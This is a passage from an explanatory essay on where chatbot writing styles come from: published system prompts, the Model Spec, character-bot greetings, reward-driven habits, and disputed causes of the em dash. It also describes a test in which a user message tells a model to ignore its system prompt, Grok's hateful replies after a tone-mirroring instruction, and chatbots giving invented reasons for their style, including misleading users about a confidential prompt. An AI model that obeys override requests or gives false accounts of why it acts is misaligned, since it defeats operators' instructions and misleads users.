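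A check can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If β is 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a passing answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that passed 10% of the time would then pass more than 99.9% of the time. Unlike a rater who likes bold text, the check rewards capitals only when the prompt asks for them, so training on it should make the model more likely to use capitals when asked without making them a default.

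Models seem to need a lot of practice to follow instructions well. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares models trained on full sets of examples with models trained on smaller, carefully selected subsets. Selection helped on tests of knowledge, but in all four settings the model trained on the full set did best on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The paper attributes this to the full sets' broader coverage. They also contained more examples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of number.

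By September 2025, instructions to write in all capitals or all lowercase had become too easy to be a useful test. *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models* (2025), which tests whether models follow format instructions when they write requests to other software, left them out because models often got 90% to 100% of them right. IFEval's prompts are single requests, however, so a high score doesn't show that a model will keep following an instruction in a system prompt through a long conversation.

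### Anthropic's rules on formatting

Anthropic publishes dated system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) calls Anthropic the only major lab that does so for its chat products, although xAI had posted changes to the prompts for its Grok chatbot on GitHub in July 2025.

Anthropic relaxed its rules on lists during 2026. The Opus 4.7 version is in Anthropic's *System Prompts* and the Opus 5 version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compares the two versions in between:

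| Model and date | Rule on lists in reports and explanations |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | "never include bullets, numbered lists, or excessive bolded text anywhere", unless asked |
| Fable 5, released 9 June 2026 | almost the same |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | lists if asked, or if the content is "multifaceted enough that they help with clarity" |
| Opus 5, 9 November 2026 | the same as Fable 5.1 |

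In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic also tells Claude not to use formatting in friendly or emotional chats, because formatting "lends a more formal and professional tone". If a user in such a chat asks Claude why it isn't using bullet points, Claude can draw on that stated reason.

Other rules deal with pet words and punctuation. The Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 prompts both tell Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The Opus 5 prompt also tells it to avoid asides set off by em dashes, "not X, but Y" sentences and stock phrases such as "worth noting".

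Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests that people can often read a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do before its developer told it not to. Breunig reads the rule about "honestly" this way, as a quick fix for a habit that Anthropic either found hard to train out or noticed too late. That is plausible, because a company has little reason to ban a word its model rarely uses, but the ban isn't evidence of what caused the habit.

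The published prompts don't apply to the API, through which other companies use Claude in their own products. Willison notes that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code, its programming tool, or Claude Cowork, its tool for office work. So the same model may use more lists in another company's product than on Anthropic's website.

Anthropic also has a constitution, a document about the character and values it wants Claude to have, and published the full text on 21 January 2026. Willison, in *31 posts tagged “ai-personality”*, puts it at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the Opus 4.5 system prompt. Anthropic has confirmed that it used an earlier version in training, including supervised learning. Any effect of the constitution on style therefore comes through the weights and can appear in the API as well as on the website.

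### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec, and trains its models to follow it. In the first version, from May 2024, OpenAI (2024) described a setting called "interactive", which was on by default and made the model use Markdown and a chatty style. Developers who wanted to pass answers to other software could have turned it off. By February 2025, the setting was no longer on the document's list.

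The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the developer who builds the application, then the user's. If a developer requires plain text and a user asks for bold, the model is supposed to stick to plain text. The lowest level contains guidelines, which context alone can override. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. The same version gives default formatting advice in a section called "Use appropriate style", according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

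On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised the document again and retired most of its detailed style guidance, according to the copy of the announcement in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. This wouldn't by itself change how existing models write, because it doesn't change their weights.

The Model Spec describes what OpenAI intends, which isn't always what its models do. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports compliance in the mid-to-high 80s for the later GPT-5 models it tested. The test covered every part of the document that deals with text, so the figure isn't specific to style.

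OpenAI also sets some of ChatGPT's style in a system prompt. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 22 January 2026 list a "Personality System Prompt Update" to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. On 10 February the company changed the same model's style in both ChatGPT and the API. The second change may have involved the model's weights, but it could also have been another prompt, since OpenAI can add system messages to API requests.

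On 16 March OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Users had complained about clickbait offers earlier that month. The announcement shows that OpenAI considered the phrasing a problem, but not whether it came from a prompt or from training.

### Settings that users control

ChatGPT users can choose a base style and tone, and adjust traits such as warmth and emoji use. Claude users can write preferences about tone and formatting, and separately choose a writing style. These settings can stay in force across conversations, so a user may forget choosing them and mistake their effects for a habit of the chatbot.

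Many of these settings probably work by adding text to the prompt, as the retired Nerdy personality did. For example, choosing fewer emojis from a menu could add a sentence that the user never sees. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) says that personalisation in the company's own products should never override anything above guideline level. A setting can therefore replace a default, such as how often the chatbot uses headings, but it can't remove a safety rule.

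### Character bots

A character bot plays a fictional person. Its creator usually writes a description, a greeting and perhaps some sample dialogue, and the app places these before the conversation. The greeting appears as the bot's first message, although the model didn't write it. OpenAI's API also lets developers include assistant messages that the assistant never generated.

Many of these bots describe actions between asterisks, as people do in online role-play. A greeting might put asterisks around "leans against the door", which Markdown apps display in italics. The greeting is an example of how the character writes, so the model's next reply is likely to include an action too. Similarly, a drill sergeant whose sample lines are in capitals will probably keep writing in capitals, though the creator's prompt contains no instruction to do so.

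A simple model shows how long a greeting can matter. Let a be the probability that a reply contains an action if the message before it did, and b the probability if it didn't. After n replies, the probability of an action is:

P_n = P* + (a − b)^n × (P_0 − P*), where P* = b / (1 − a + b)

P_0 is 1 if the greeting contains an action and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a is 98% and b is 2%. In the long run, half the replies contain actions whatever the greeting was like. But the tenth reply contains one 83% of the time if the greeting did, and only 17% of the time if it didn't. A real model can draw on the whole conversation instead of only the last message, which might make an early style last longer.

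### Copying the user and earlier answers

Ordinary assistants can pick up a style from the conversation in the same way. A base model learns from its training text to keep a style going, as Freeburg's test with Markdown headings suggested. Later training can weaken this tendency, for instance with examples in which a user writes an angry message in capitals and the assistant replies calmly in mixed case.

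Developers sometimes explicitly tell a chatbot to copy the user's style. In the Opus 4.7 system prompt, Anthropic allows emojis only if the user asks for them or has just used one, and swearing only if the user asks for it or swears a lot. When Claude answers an emoji with an emoji, the cause could be this rule, a habit from training or the influence of the earlier text in the conversation.

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began posting offensive replies on X. According to a statement from the @grok account that Willison quotes, xAI traced the behaviour to three lines in the prompt by running ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. One of the lines told Grok to understand a post's tone, context and language and "Reflect that in your response." According to the statement, the instruction to follow the user's tone made Grok go along with earlier posts in a thread,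 even hateful ones.

Changing the prompt while keeping the weights fixed is a good way to test whether a line affects the replies. But the statement contains no figures, and the other two lines, about being blunt and replying like a human, may have contributed to the same replies. The incident was also about tone and opinions, so it is only indirect evidence about capitals or punctuation.

Andersson, Dillitzer and their colleagues varied the letter case of prompts to study accuracy and attention. Their experiments don't show whether people who write in all capitals or all lowercase get answers in the same style.

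### Capitals used for emphasis

Operators often put important words of a prompt in capitals. The Decoder's *Maybe it makes sense to yell at ChatGPT or say "please"* describes a leaked prompt for DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. In it, OpenAI forbade ChatGPT to list the image descriptions it had used, with the words "DO NOT UNDER ANY CIRCUMSTANCES". The article speculates that models may give capitals special attention.

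In *Does SHOUTING at LLMs help?*, Anand used the system prompt to instruct each model to reply only with "42", then told it in a user message to ignore that and give today's date, in either ordinary case or capitals. Among models that usually obeyed the system prompt, capitals made the user's request about 2% to 3% more effective. With ten trials per model, a single answer changes that model's rate by 10 points, so the difference must be an average over several models and may well be chance. Anand also describes the data as "not too strong".

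These observations concern whether models follow instructions written in capitals, not whether they write in capitals themselves. Anand's test could hardly have measured the latter, because "42" has no letters and the only letters in a date may be in the name of the month.

Everyday use suggests that capitals used for emphasis in a prompt don't usually make a chatbot write whole answers in capitals. Anthropic's prompts for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 contain "NEVER", "MUST NOT" and "REFUSE" in capitals, yet Claude normally answers in mixed case. The capitals could still have a smaller effect, such as making the model put single words in capitals a little more often, and a prompt written entirely in capitals might have a larger one. The tests described here haven't shown either effect.

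### Why banning a style can fail

Getting a model to avoid a style is often harder than getting it to use one, because the instruction has to work against a habit from training. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) presents a benchmark for instructions that go against such habits, and says earlier tests neglected these instructions.

Even an effective ban can leave a few exceptions. Suppose a model uses a pet word in 2% of its sentences, and a ban divides the odds by 20, cutting the rate to about 0.1%. About 10% of 100-sentence reports will still contain the word. The operator may be pleased with the reduction even if a user who sees the word once thinks the ban had no effect.

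A prompt can also contain conflicting rules. In the Opus 4.7 prompt, Anthropic told Claude not to use lists in reports or explanations unless asked, but elsewhere allowed them where the content was multifaceted and lists were essential. A report comparing five phones could fall under both rules, and whether Claude uses a list may then depend on its trained preferences.

Earlier messages can also make a ban on a style less effective. If a chatbot has already given ten answers in bullet points, those answers are still in its input when the user asks for prose, and they make further bullet points more likely. In a very long ChatGPT conversation, the request can drop out of the input. OpenAI shortens such conversations by prioritizing the newest and most relevant text, and acknowledges that users may not know which parts are still in the input. In long conversations, Anthropic sometimes adds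 a reminder to the end of the user's message to help Claude follow its instructions.

Banning bullets may also leave a bullet-like style in place. Breunig complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing curt points into dense paragraphs. He blames this partly on the system prompt, which discouraged bullets without explaining why. He could be right, because removing the bullet marks from a list doesn't turn it into connected prose. But he gives no measurements, and training could have produced the same clipped sentences. If the models also write this way through the API, without Anthropic's prompt, the prompt can't be the whole cause.

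Models that follow instructions well can take them too literally. Breunig notes that the Fable 5 prompt gave exact numbers of searches for different kinds of question, while the Fable 5.1 prompt calls for as many as Claude needs. He suggests that the older wording may have made the model follow the numbers too closely. He also mentions that a reviewer, Mike Taylor, got poor slides from Fable with his existing instructions and much better slides after deleting a good part of those instructions. Similarly, a rule written to stop an older model from overusing lists could make a newer one use too few.

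### What users can't see

A bank might forbid lists in its system prompt because its app can't display Markdown. A customer who can't see the prompt could easily conclude that the model prefers plain paragraphs. OpenAI acknowledges in the February 2025 Model Spec that users may not know about system or developer messages. Developers who build on its API may not know about the system messages that OpenAI adds, either.

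Users of the same product can also get different styles. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on its free and Go plans, but left the main GPT-6 model on its Plus and Pro plans unchanged. A free user and a Plus user could therefore describe GPT-6's style differently and both be right. Anthropic sends some requests intended for its Fable models to Opus 5 when a safety system flags them, which it says happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If the two models write differently, a user might notice a sudden change in style and attribute it to the wrong cause.

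OpenAI promised in October 2025 to be more transparent when it significantly changes ChatGPT's behaviour, for example through system messages. In January 2026 it announced a new personality prompt in a release note, which described the intended effect but didn't give the text.

Users sometimes get a chatbot to recite its hidden prompt, but the model may invent parts of it. Richard Weiss had seen earlier Claude models invent text this way when, in late 2025, he extracted what seemed to be a section of the Opus 4.5 system prompt. He generated the text ten times, and the only difference was one missing parenthesis, so the model was unlikely to be inventing it. Anthropic then confirmed that the text was based on a real document, the early version of its constitution. The recitation was mostly accurate, but Anthropic had used the document in training and never in the system prompt.

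## The em dash, a habit whose cause is disputed

OpenAI could trace the goblins because it had the rewards and the training data. Outsiders have had only the chatbots' answers to help them explain the em dash, the long dash that sets off an aside or marks a break in thought. They have proposed several causes, and no company has published a full account. The em dash is still useful for comparing explanations because a program can count it exactly, and people have done so for dozens of models.

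Most keyboards have no key for the em dash, so some readers treat it as proof that a machine wrote the text. 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash* tells the story of Bryan Vance, a Portland journalist. A Reddit user saw em dashes in his newsletter about grocery prices and accused him of writing it with ChatGPT, but Vance had typed the dashes himself.

### Five explanations and their predictions

One explanation is that dashes are convenient for a program that writes one token at a time. Lamba, in *The Optionality Trap*, points out that a model has to choose a punctuation mark before it has written the rest of the sentence. A colon commits it to an explanation and a semicolon to a parallel thought, but almost anything can follow a dash. Lamba predicts that models will overuse dashes most where many continuations are plausible. He also cites Maria Sukhareva's argument that a dash can save tokens, since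 removing one often makes the sentence longer. If convenience were the main cause, all chatbots would have the habit, because they all write one token at a time.

One theory is that the habit comes from the dialect of the raters. According to Goedecke's *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, OpenAI hired many of them in countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, where "delve" is more common than in American or British English. If raters also rewarded dashes because they were used to them, African English should contain a lot of dashes.

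Goedecke himself favours the explanation that models picked up the habit from old books. GPT-3.5, from November 2022, hardly used em dashes, and he reports that GPT-4o used about ten times as many. Between those two releases, AI companies sought better training text. Court filings show that Anthropic began scanning printed books in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar. He cites a study in which dashes peaked at about 0.35% of the word count in 1860, compared with 0.25% to 0.275% in recent decades. On this theory, a model should use dashes about as often as the books it learned from.

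Freeburg argues in *The Last Fingerprint* that the em dashes in chatbots' prose are a habit carried over from Markdown. The em dash has no function in Markdown, but hyphens begin list items and rows of hyphens separate sections, so a model might learn that dashes of any kind mark boundaries. A model told not to use Markdown drops its headings and lists, but the theory predicts that it will keep using em dashes, because they are also ordinary punctuation.

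The last explanation is that people like em dashes. When the podcaster Theo Von asked Sam Altman about ChatGPT's dashes, Altman replied that "a lot of users like em dashes, so we added more em dashes". He also said there were now too many. If taste is the cause, models should differ in how much they use the dash, depending on what each company rewarded.

### Twelve models with and without a ban on Markdown

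In February and March 2026 Freeburg asked twelve chat models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. Each model wrote one set of essays with no further instructions and another after being told to write flowing prose without Markdown. This produced about 240,000 words. (Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on only three topics because of limits on its use.) For comparison, Freeburg counted the dashes in eight published essays by people, 57,232 words in all. The rates are per 1,000 words:

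| Model | Dashes, no instruction | Dashes, Markdown banned | Markdown marks, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 | 6.15 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.51 | 0.18 | 5.36 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.16 | 4.23 | 6.03 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 | 5.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
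| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Human essays | 3.23 | | |

The human rates ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so at least one of the eight essays had a higher rate of em dashes than any model's average. Eight models were above the human average and four were below it, so the claim that chatbots overuse em dashes is true of only some of them.

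The ban removed almost all Markdown from every model's output, but its effect on dashes varied widely. GPT-4.1 used 14% fewer dashes and Claude Opus 4.6 used 98% fewer, although the instruction didn't mention them.

Freeburg then ran a second experiment on four of the models, with a further condition that also told them not to use em dashes:

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
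|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Markdown banned | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Markdown and dashes banned | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-4.1 used more em dashes than the average human essay even when told not to use any. In the first row, GPT-5.4's rate without instructions was 1.43 in the first experiment and 0.75 in the second, which gives an idea of how noisy the counts are.

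### Why convenience isn't enough

The two Llama models wrote about 40,000 words without an em dash, and Freeburg checked that they weren't using double hyphens or the shorter en dash instead. Llama models write one token at a time like the others, and leaving a sentence open-ended should be as convenient for them as for GPT-4.1, so convenience alone can't explain the habit.

In *Dash It All! Is AI Em Dash Addiction Real?*, Chambers found the same in more models. He gave 27 models five prompts, each asking for a paragraph of about 100 words. The eight Llama models produced no em dashes in 40 answers, or roughly 4,000 words. At Freeburg's average for human writing, that much text would contain about 13. Palmyra X5, a model from the company Writer, had the highest rate, at 2.17 per 100 words, while its predecessor, Palmyra X4, used none. The exact rates mean little because each model wrote only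 about 500 words, but the two Palmyra models still differed by about eleven dashes.

Counting only em dashes can understate how often a model uses dashes. Chambers found that Claude Opus 4.1 used en dashes instead, and that Claude Sonnet 4 tended to do the same, although Sonnet 4 wrote many em dashes for Freeburg. Keleher, in *Your dashes suggest which model you’re copy-pasting from*, counted both characters in answers from 17 models and found 13 spaced en dashes in those from Llama 4 Maverick. So the newer Llama sometimes uses a dash to break up a sentence, and the two older ones remain the clearest exceptions.

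Goedecke's other objections to the convenience theory are that commas are about as flexible as dashes and just as short, and that GPT-3.5 wrote one token at a time without overusing dashes. He also doubts the evidence that dashes save tokens. When models were asked to paraphrase sentences containing dashes, the results were longer, but paraphrases of sentences without dashes might be longer too.

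Convenience could still help explain where a model puts its dashes once it has the habit. Nobody has yet tested Lamba's prediction about open-ended sentences. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on the "not X, but Y" construction, suggests another way that writing token by token could matter. A model can't take back a token the way a person can delete the fifth dash on a page before anyone sees it, so its learned habits appear unedited. That applies to any habit and doesn't explain why a model would learn this one.

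### How many dashes old books could supply

Goedecke's own figures are the main problem for his theory. He estimates that books from the late 1800s and early 1900s contain about 30% more em dashes than contemporary prose. If a model used em dashes as often as its training text does, replacing all the contemporary prose in that text with old books would multiply the model's em dashes by 1.3, not by ten.

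The absolute rates don't fit either. The 1860 peak is about 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words, a third of GPT-4.1's rate. Some novels do reach that level. By 99% Invisible's count, *Moby-Dick* has about 8 dashes per 1,000 words and *Jane Eyre* about 11. But a company that buys millions of books will get a dash rate closer to the average than to that of *Jane Eyre*.

Old books could have a larger effect if the text they replaced had very few dashes. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) gives a rate of 0.038% for a sample of the Pile, or about 0.38 per 1,000. That rate would rise ninefold, to 3.5, only if old books replaced the entire collection. If they made up a tenth of it, the average would rise to about 0.69, slightly less than double.

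A model might instead take its punctuation mainly from its best-edited sources when it writes an essay. This explanation would also have to account for why the model favours those sources for punctuation but not for vocabulary. Goedecke raises this difficulty himself, asking why chatbots don't sound more like *Moby-Dick*. He also admits that he is guessing at when OpenAI began scanning books, and that newly scanned books may not be older than the pirated ones companies used before.

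The timing suggests that something changed after GPT-3.5. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, examined 69,632 medical preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. The share of discussion sections with at least one em dash stayed near 4% through 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, then rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. Sections that authors have little reason to polish, such as acknowledgements, showed essentially no rise. This pattern would fit researchers using chatbots if only the later ones wrote many dashes, but it would also fit researchers taking up chatbots slowly. Nor can it show whether new books or new ratings caused any change in the models, since both could have changed between one model and the next.

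### Whether the dashes come from Markdown

The table of twelve models gives Freeburg's theory some support. When given no instructions, models that use more Markdown also tend to use more dashes, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. But Claude Opus 4.6 has one of the highest dash rates and uses little Markdown. The correlation could also arise if some companies rewarded both habits, with neither causing the other.

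The more direct evidence comes from comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after it was made into a chat model. The base model wrote 4 em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, and the tuned model wrote none in 9,241. Markdown features fell from 28 to 5. Freeburg takes the four dashes as a sign of a latent tendency, picked up from Markdown, that later training can strengthen or remove.

The base model wrote only four dashes, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3 per 1,000. Even the top of that range doesn't look like a special tendency. Mahapatra's rates for two public text collections, the Pile and Dolma, are about 0.4 and 0.7 per 1,000, and McGill OSS's *Why Did LLMs Steal Our Em-Dashes?* gives a rate of 1.6 for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. (Mahapatra's paper is inconsistent about whether its rates are per word or per token, so the comparison is rough.) A model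 that simply reproduced the punctuation of ordinary web text would write about as many dashes as the base Llama did, without any influence from Markdown.

The comparison also comes from a model family in which later training reduced the dashes. Freeburg contrasts Llama with an OpenAI rate of 14.03 per 1,000 to show that training can also increase them, and cites the table for the experiment that banned dashes. The figure isn't in that table. It comes from a separate test in which GPT-4.1 wrote essays of up to 5,000 words on three topics. OpenAI hasn't released the base model of GPT-4.1, so nobody outside the company can tell whether later training raised its rate or by how much.

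Another reason Llama is a poor test of the theory is that Meta removed Markdown markers from Llama 3's web data, while Freeburg assumes that all twelve models learned from text full of Markdown. A supporter could say that Llama has no dashes because it saw less Markdown. The base model's 28 Markdown features show that it had learned some Markdown anyway, perhaps from code repositories.

The effect of the ban is also hard to interpret. Freeburg expected em dashes to survive because they are acceptable in prose. Most did in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, but most or all disappeared in the three Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Freeburg attributes both outcomes to differences in later training, but concedes that this makes the account hard to falsify, since training can be said to have strengthened the tendency wherever the rate is high and suppressed it wherever the rate is low. A better test would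 use models trained on text with almost no Markdown, such as transcripts of speech. If the account is right, these models should write few em dashes even before any tuning.

Freeburg also considers whether raters reward em dashes for making prose sound educated, but objects that semicolons sound educated too and don't persist in the same way when Markdown is banned. The experiments counted only em dashes and Markdown marks, so they provide no evidence about semicolons.

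### Whose taste the dashes reflect

The dialect theory has the least support. In a collection of Nigerian English, Goedecke found em dashes at a rate of 0.022% of words, about a tenth of the rate he cites for English in general. This count may be too low, because some collections replace dashes with simpler characters. That is why Czuma's first searches of PubMed, the largest database of medical papers, found no em dashes. Still, the theory requires African English to have more em dashes than other kinds of English, and nobody has shown that it does.

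Raters anywhere could still like dashes that they wouldn't type themselves, and even a weak preference could produce a large increase. Suppose each dash adds 0.23 to the reward and β is 0.1. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of a dash by e^2.3, or about ten, which matches the rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Yet a rater with this preference would choose an answer with one extra dash over an otherwise identical one only 56% of the time. A dislike of the same strength would cut the base Llama's rate to about one dash in 20,000 words. Taste can therefore account for both GPT-4.1 and Llama, but because it can be made to fit any result, this explanation needs evidence of what the raters preferred.

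Altman's remark is the only such evidence from inside a company. He was in a position to know, and an admission that the company overdid something is more credible than a boast. But it was an offhand answer on a podcast, and 99% Invisible doubts that it was the whole story. He didn't say whether OpenAI added the dashes through ratings, example answers or a system prompt. GPT-4.1 used more dashes than any other model even when Freeburg ran it without a system prompt, so its habit, at least, must be in the weights.

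The remark also covers only OpenAI. Anthropic's and DeepSeek's models have the habit too, and Keleher found it in models from Mistral, Cohere and Qwen. These companies' raters may have had similar tastes, or the companies may have trained on text that ChatGPT had written. Goedecke doubts that such copying explains much of the habit in the Chinese models.

Goedecke says he doesn't know how anyone would prove or disprove that raters like dashes. One way would be to have people choose between answers with dashes and copies that use commas or full stops instead, like the matched pairs used for bold text. None of the work on dashes described here includes such a test.

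Mahapatra disputes that later training matters at all. He compared four base models with their tuned versions on 24 features of style, including em dashes, and found no statistically significant difference in how far each departed from ordinary text. But the test was too weak to support that conclusion, since even a thirteenfold rise in the average departure in one pair didn't count as significant.

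Mahapatra's counts of em dashes also conflict with other researchers' counts. On average, his 13 models used them at 18.4% of the rate in the training text. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 129% of the training text's, or about 0.5 per 1,000, but Freeburg measured 4.16 for the same model. Their figures for Claude 3.5 Haiku differ by a factor of at least 15. The prompts differed, since Mahapatra asked for analyses of subjects such as globalisation and cryptocurrency, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap. Keleher's and Chambers's counts are closer to Freeburg's. If Mahapatra's software missed dashes in the models' answers, it may have missed some in the training text as well, which would make his figures for the Pile and Dolma too low.

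### What has changed since

On 14 November 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would finally leave out em dashes if users asked for this in their custom instructions, calling it a "small-but-happy win". OpenAI confirmed the change on Threads, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence*. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* cautions that a request in the chat itself might still fail. The announcement was about following an instruction, so ChatGPT could still use em dashes for users who hadn't given it.

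OpenAI's default seems to have changed as well. In Freeburg's test, GPT-5.4 used no Markdown and less than half as many dashes as the average human essay. Keleher's count, which covers some newer models, gives dashes as a percentage without naming the unit. It is probably a percentage of characters, because GPT-4.1's 0.182% would then be about 11 dashes per 1,000 words, close to Freeburg's figure. If so, GPT-5 used about 8 per 1,000 words, GPT-5.5 about 4 and Claude Opus 4.7 about 7. Keleher asked for blog, Reddit and LinkedIn posts, so the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 may come from the prompts.

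Keleher also noticed that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 seem to vary at random between em dashes with and without spaces from one answer to the next, but to use the same style throughout each answer. This is an example of earlier tokens setting the style of later ones. This effect might help explain why GPT-4.1 used more em dashes per 1,000 words in long essays than in short ones, if each dash makes the next more likely. Freeburg attributes the increase to the greater number of transitions in a long essay, but a longer essay doesn't need more transitions per 1,000 words.

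The cause will probably become harder to find in future models. The Medium is the Message (2026) reports that em dashes became 5.7 times as common between 2021 and April 2026 in a sample of 1,276 Substack essays. As text like this enters new training data, a base model can learn to use many dashes from the web alone, whatever started the habit in 2023 or 2024. Researchers comparing base and tuned models would then find the dashes already present in the base model, and might conclude that ratings played no part in starting the habit even if they did.

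On current evidence, no cause that all chatbots share can explain the habit on its own, because models differ in how much they use em dashes. Old books alone are also an unlikely explanation, given the size of the increase. Training text, whether books, Markdown or edited prose in general, could still have supplied a habit that later training amplified. For OpenAI's models, the best-supported account is that the company increased the dashes because users liked them, though this relies on Altman's word. For Claude, DeepSeek and the rest, nobody has published evidence that would separate the effects of raters' taste, example answers and text copied from other chatbots.

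## Why a model's stated reason for its style can be invented

A user can ask a chatbot why it uses capitals or em dashes. The chatbot's answer may be right, but it isn't guaranteed to depend on what caused the style.

### What happens when a user asks

When a user asks "Why do you write in capitals?", the reply comes from the same kind of distribution as any other answer:

p_θ(explanation | system prompt, conversation, question)

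When asked why it writes in capitals, the model is likely to give a reason that people give for doing so, such as legibility or emphasis, regardless of the actual cause.

The transcript contains the capitals but not the computation that produced them. The model recomputes the same internal states when it processes its earlier answers, so an explanation could in principle draw on them. But *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) points out that explaining is a separate computation, which may instead build a plausible story from the answer alone.

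*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the problem with a guessing game. A user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". If the model always picks the most likely token up to that point, every game reaches the same state. If the user then asks for the number and the software samples the answer at random, one game may end with 7 and another with 3. The model can't have settled on 7 in one game and 3 in the other before the user asked, because the games were identical until then.

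Shkolnikov applies the same reasoning to explanations. If a chatbot says in one run that it used capitals for legibility, and in another that it used the same capitals for emphasis, the cause of the capitals can't explain why its answers differ.

### A cause in the model's input

A model can most easily report what caused its output when the cause is an explicit instruction in its input. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case study in which the user's message contained an inserted line about leaving Lincoln out of a list. The model attributed the omission to the user's request.

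An operator may also tell the chatbot to keep the system prompt confidential. The chatbot can then decline to answer, say that it has instructions it can't share, or give some other reason for the capitals. Only the last misleads the user about the cause, but a user who can't see the prompt can't tell that the reason is false.

If a greeting or earlier answers set the style, the input contains no instruction to use it. To explain the style correctly, the model would have to infer that the greeting or answers influenced it, as a person reading the transcript would.

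### A cause in training

If training caused the style, the model's input usually contains no record of that, and its weights may not reflect why people chose the training examples.

Suppose two companies fine-tune copies of the same model on the same answers in capitals. One company chose capitals to help customers with poor sight, while the other took the answers from an old system that stored everything in capitals. If the training runs are exactly alike, the weights will be too, so the two chatbots will be equally likely to give any particular explanation for their capitals. If both say they use capitals to help people with poor sight, only the first company's chatbot will be right.

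In general, an explanation is evidence for a cause only if the model would have been less likely to give it had the cause been different:

odds of A over B afterwards = odds before × p(explanation | cause A) / p(explanation | cause B)

For the two companies the ratio is 1, so asking the chatbot can't help a user find out which reason was behind the capitals.

A model may still have some information about its training. Developers can put it into the example answers, and a new model's training text may include articles about older models, such as OpenAI's account of the goblins. An explanation based on such text is only as accurate as the text, just as ELIZA's reply about its capitals would have depended on what the person who typed the rule knew.

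### A cause in the model's internal state

Training affects an answer through the model's internal activity while it writes. A model that could report on this activity might correctly identify an inclination towards capitals, but the report wouldn't reveal whether the inclination came from fine-tuning examples or from ratings.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that nobody has yet shown that models monitor their own internal states. To show this, they require that a model's report on an internal state depend on that state in a way the input alone can't explain, and that the model represent something about the state, not merely be affected by it.

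Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which researchers labelled sentences according to a model's internal activity, showed the model some labelled examples and had it label new ones. The model did well, but this didn't show that it had access to its own activity, because simple classifiers that used only the input, before the model had processed it, did as well or better. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always choosing the more common label.

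In other experiments, researchers altered a model's internal activity directly and asked whether it could detect the change. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt's wording pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials, so they may have been reacting to anything unusual.

The same objection applies when a chatbot says it "tends towards capitals", because anyone who had read the transcript could say so. To count as introspection, the statement would have to depend on the model's state in some way beyond its reading of the transcript.

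### Confabulation in people

People also give false explanations of their own behaviour without meaning to deceive anyone. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes patients with certain brain lesions who confidently give plausible but false reasons for what they did, and believe them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that healthy people often do something similar.

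In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which were meant to bring a particular word to mind later. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected word, from 10% to 20%.

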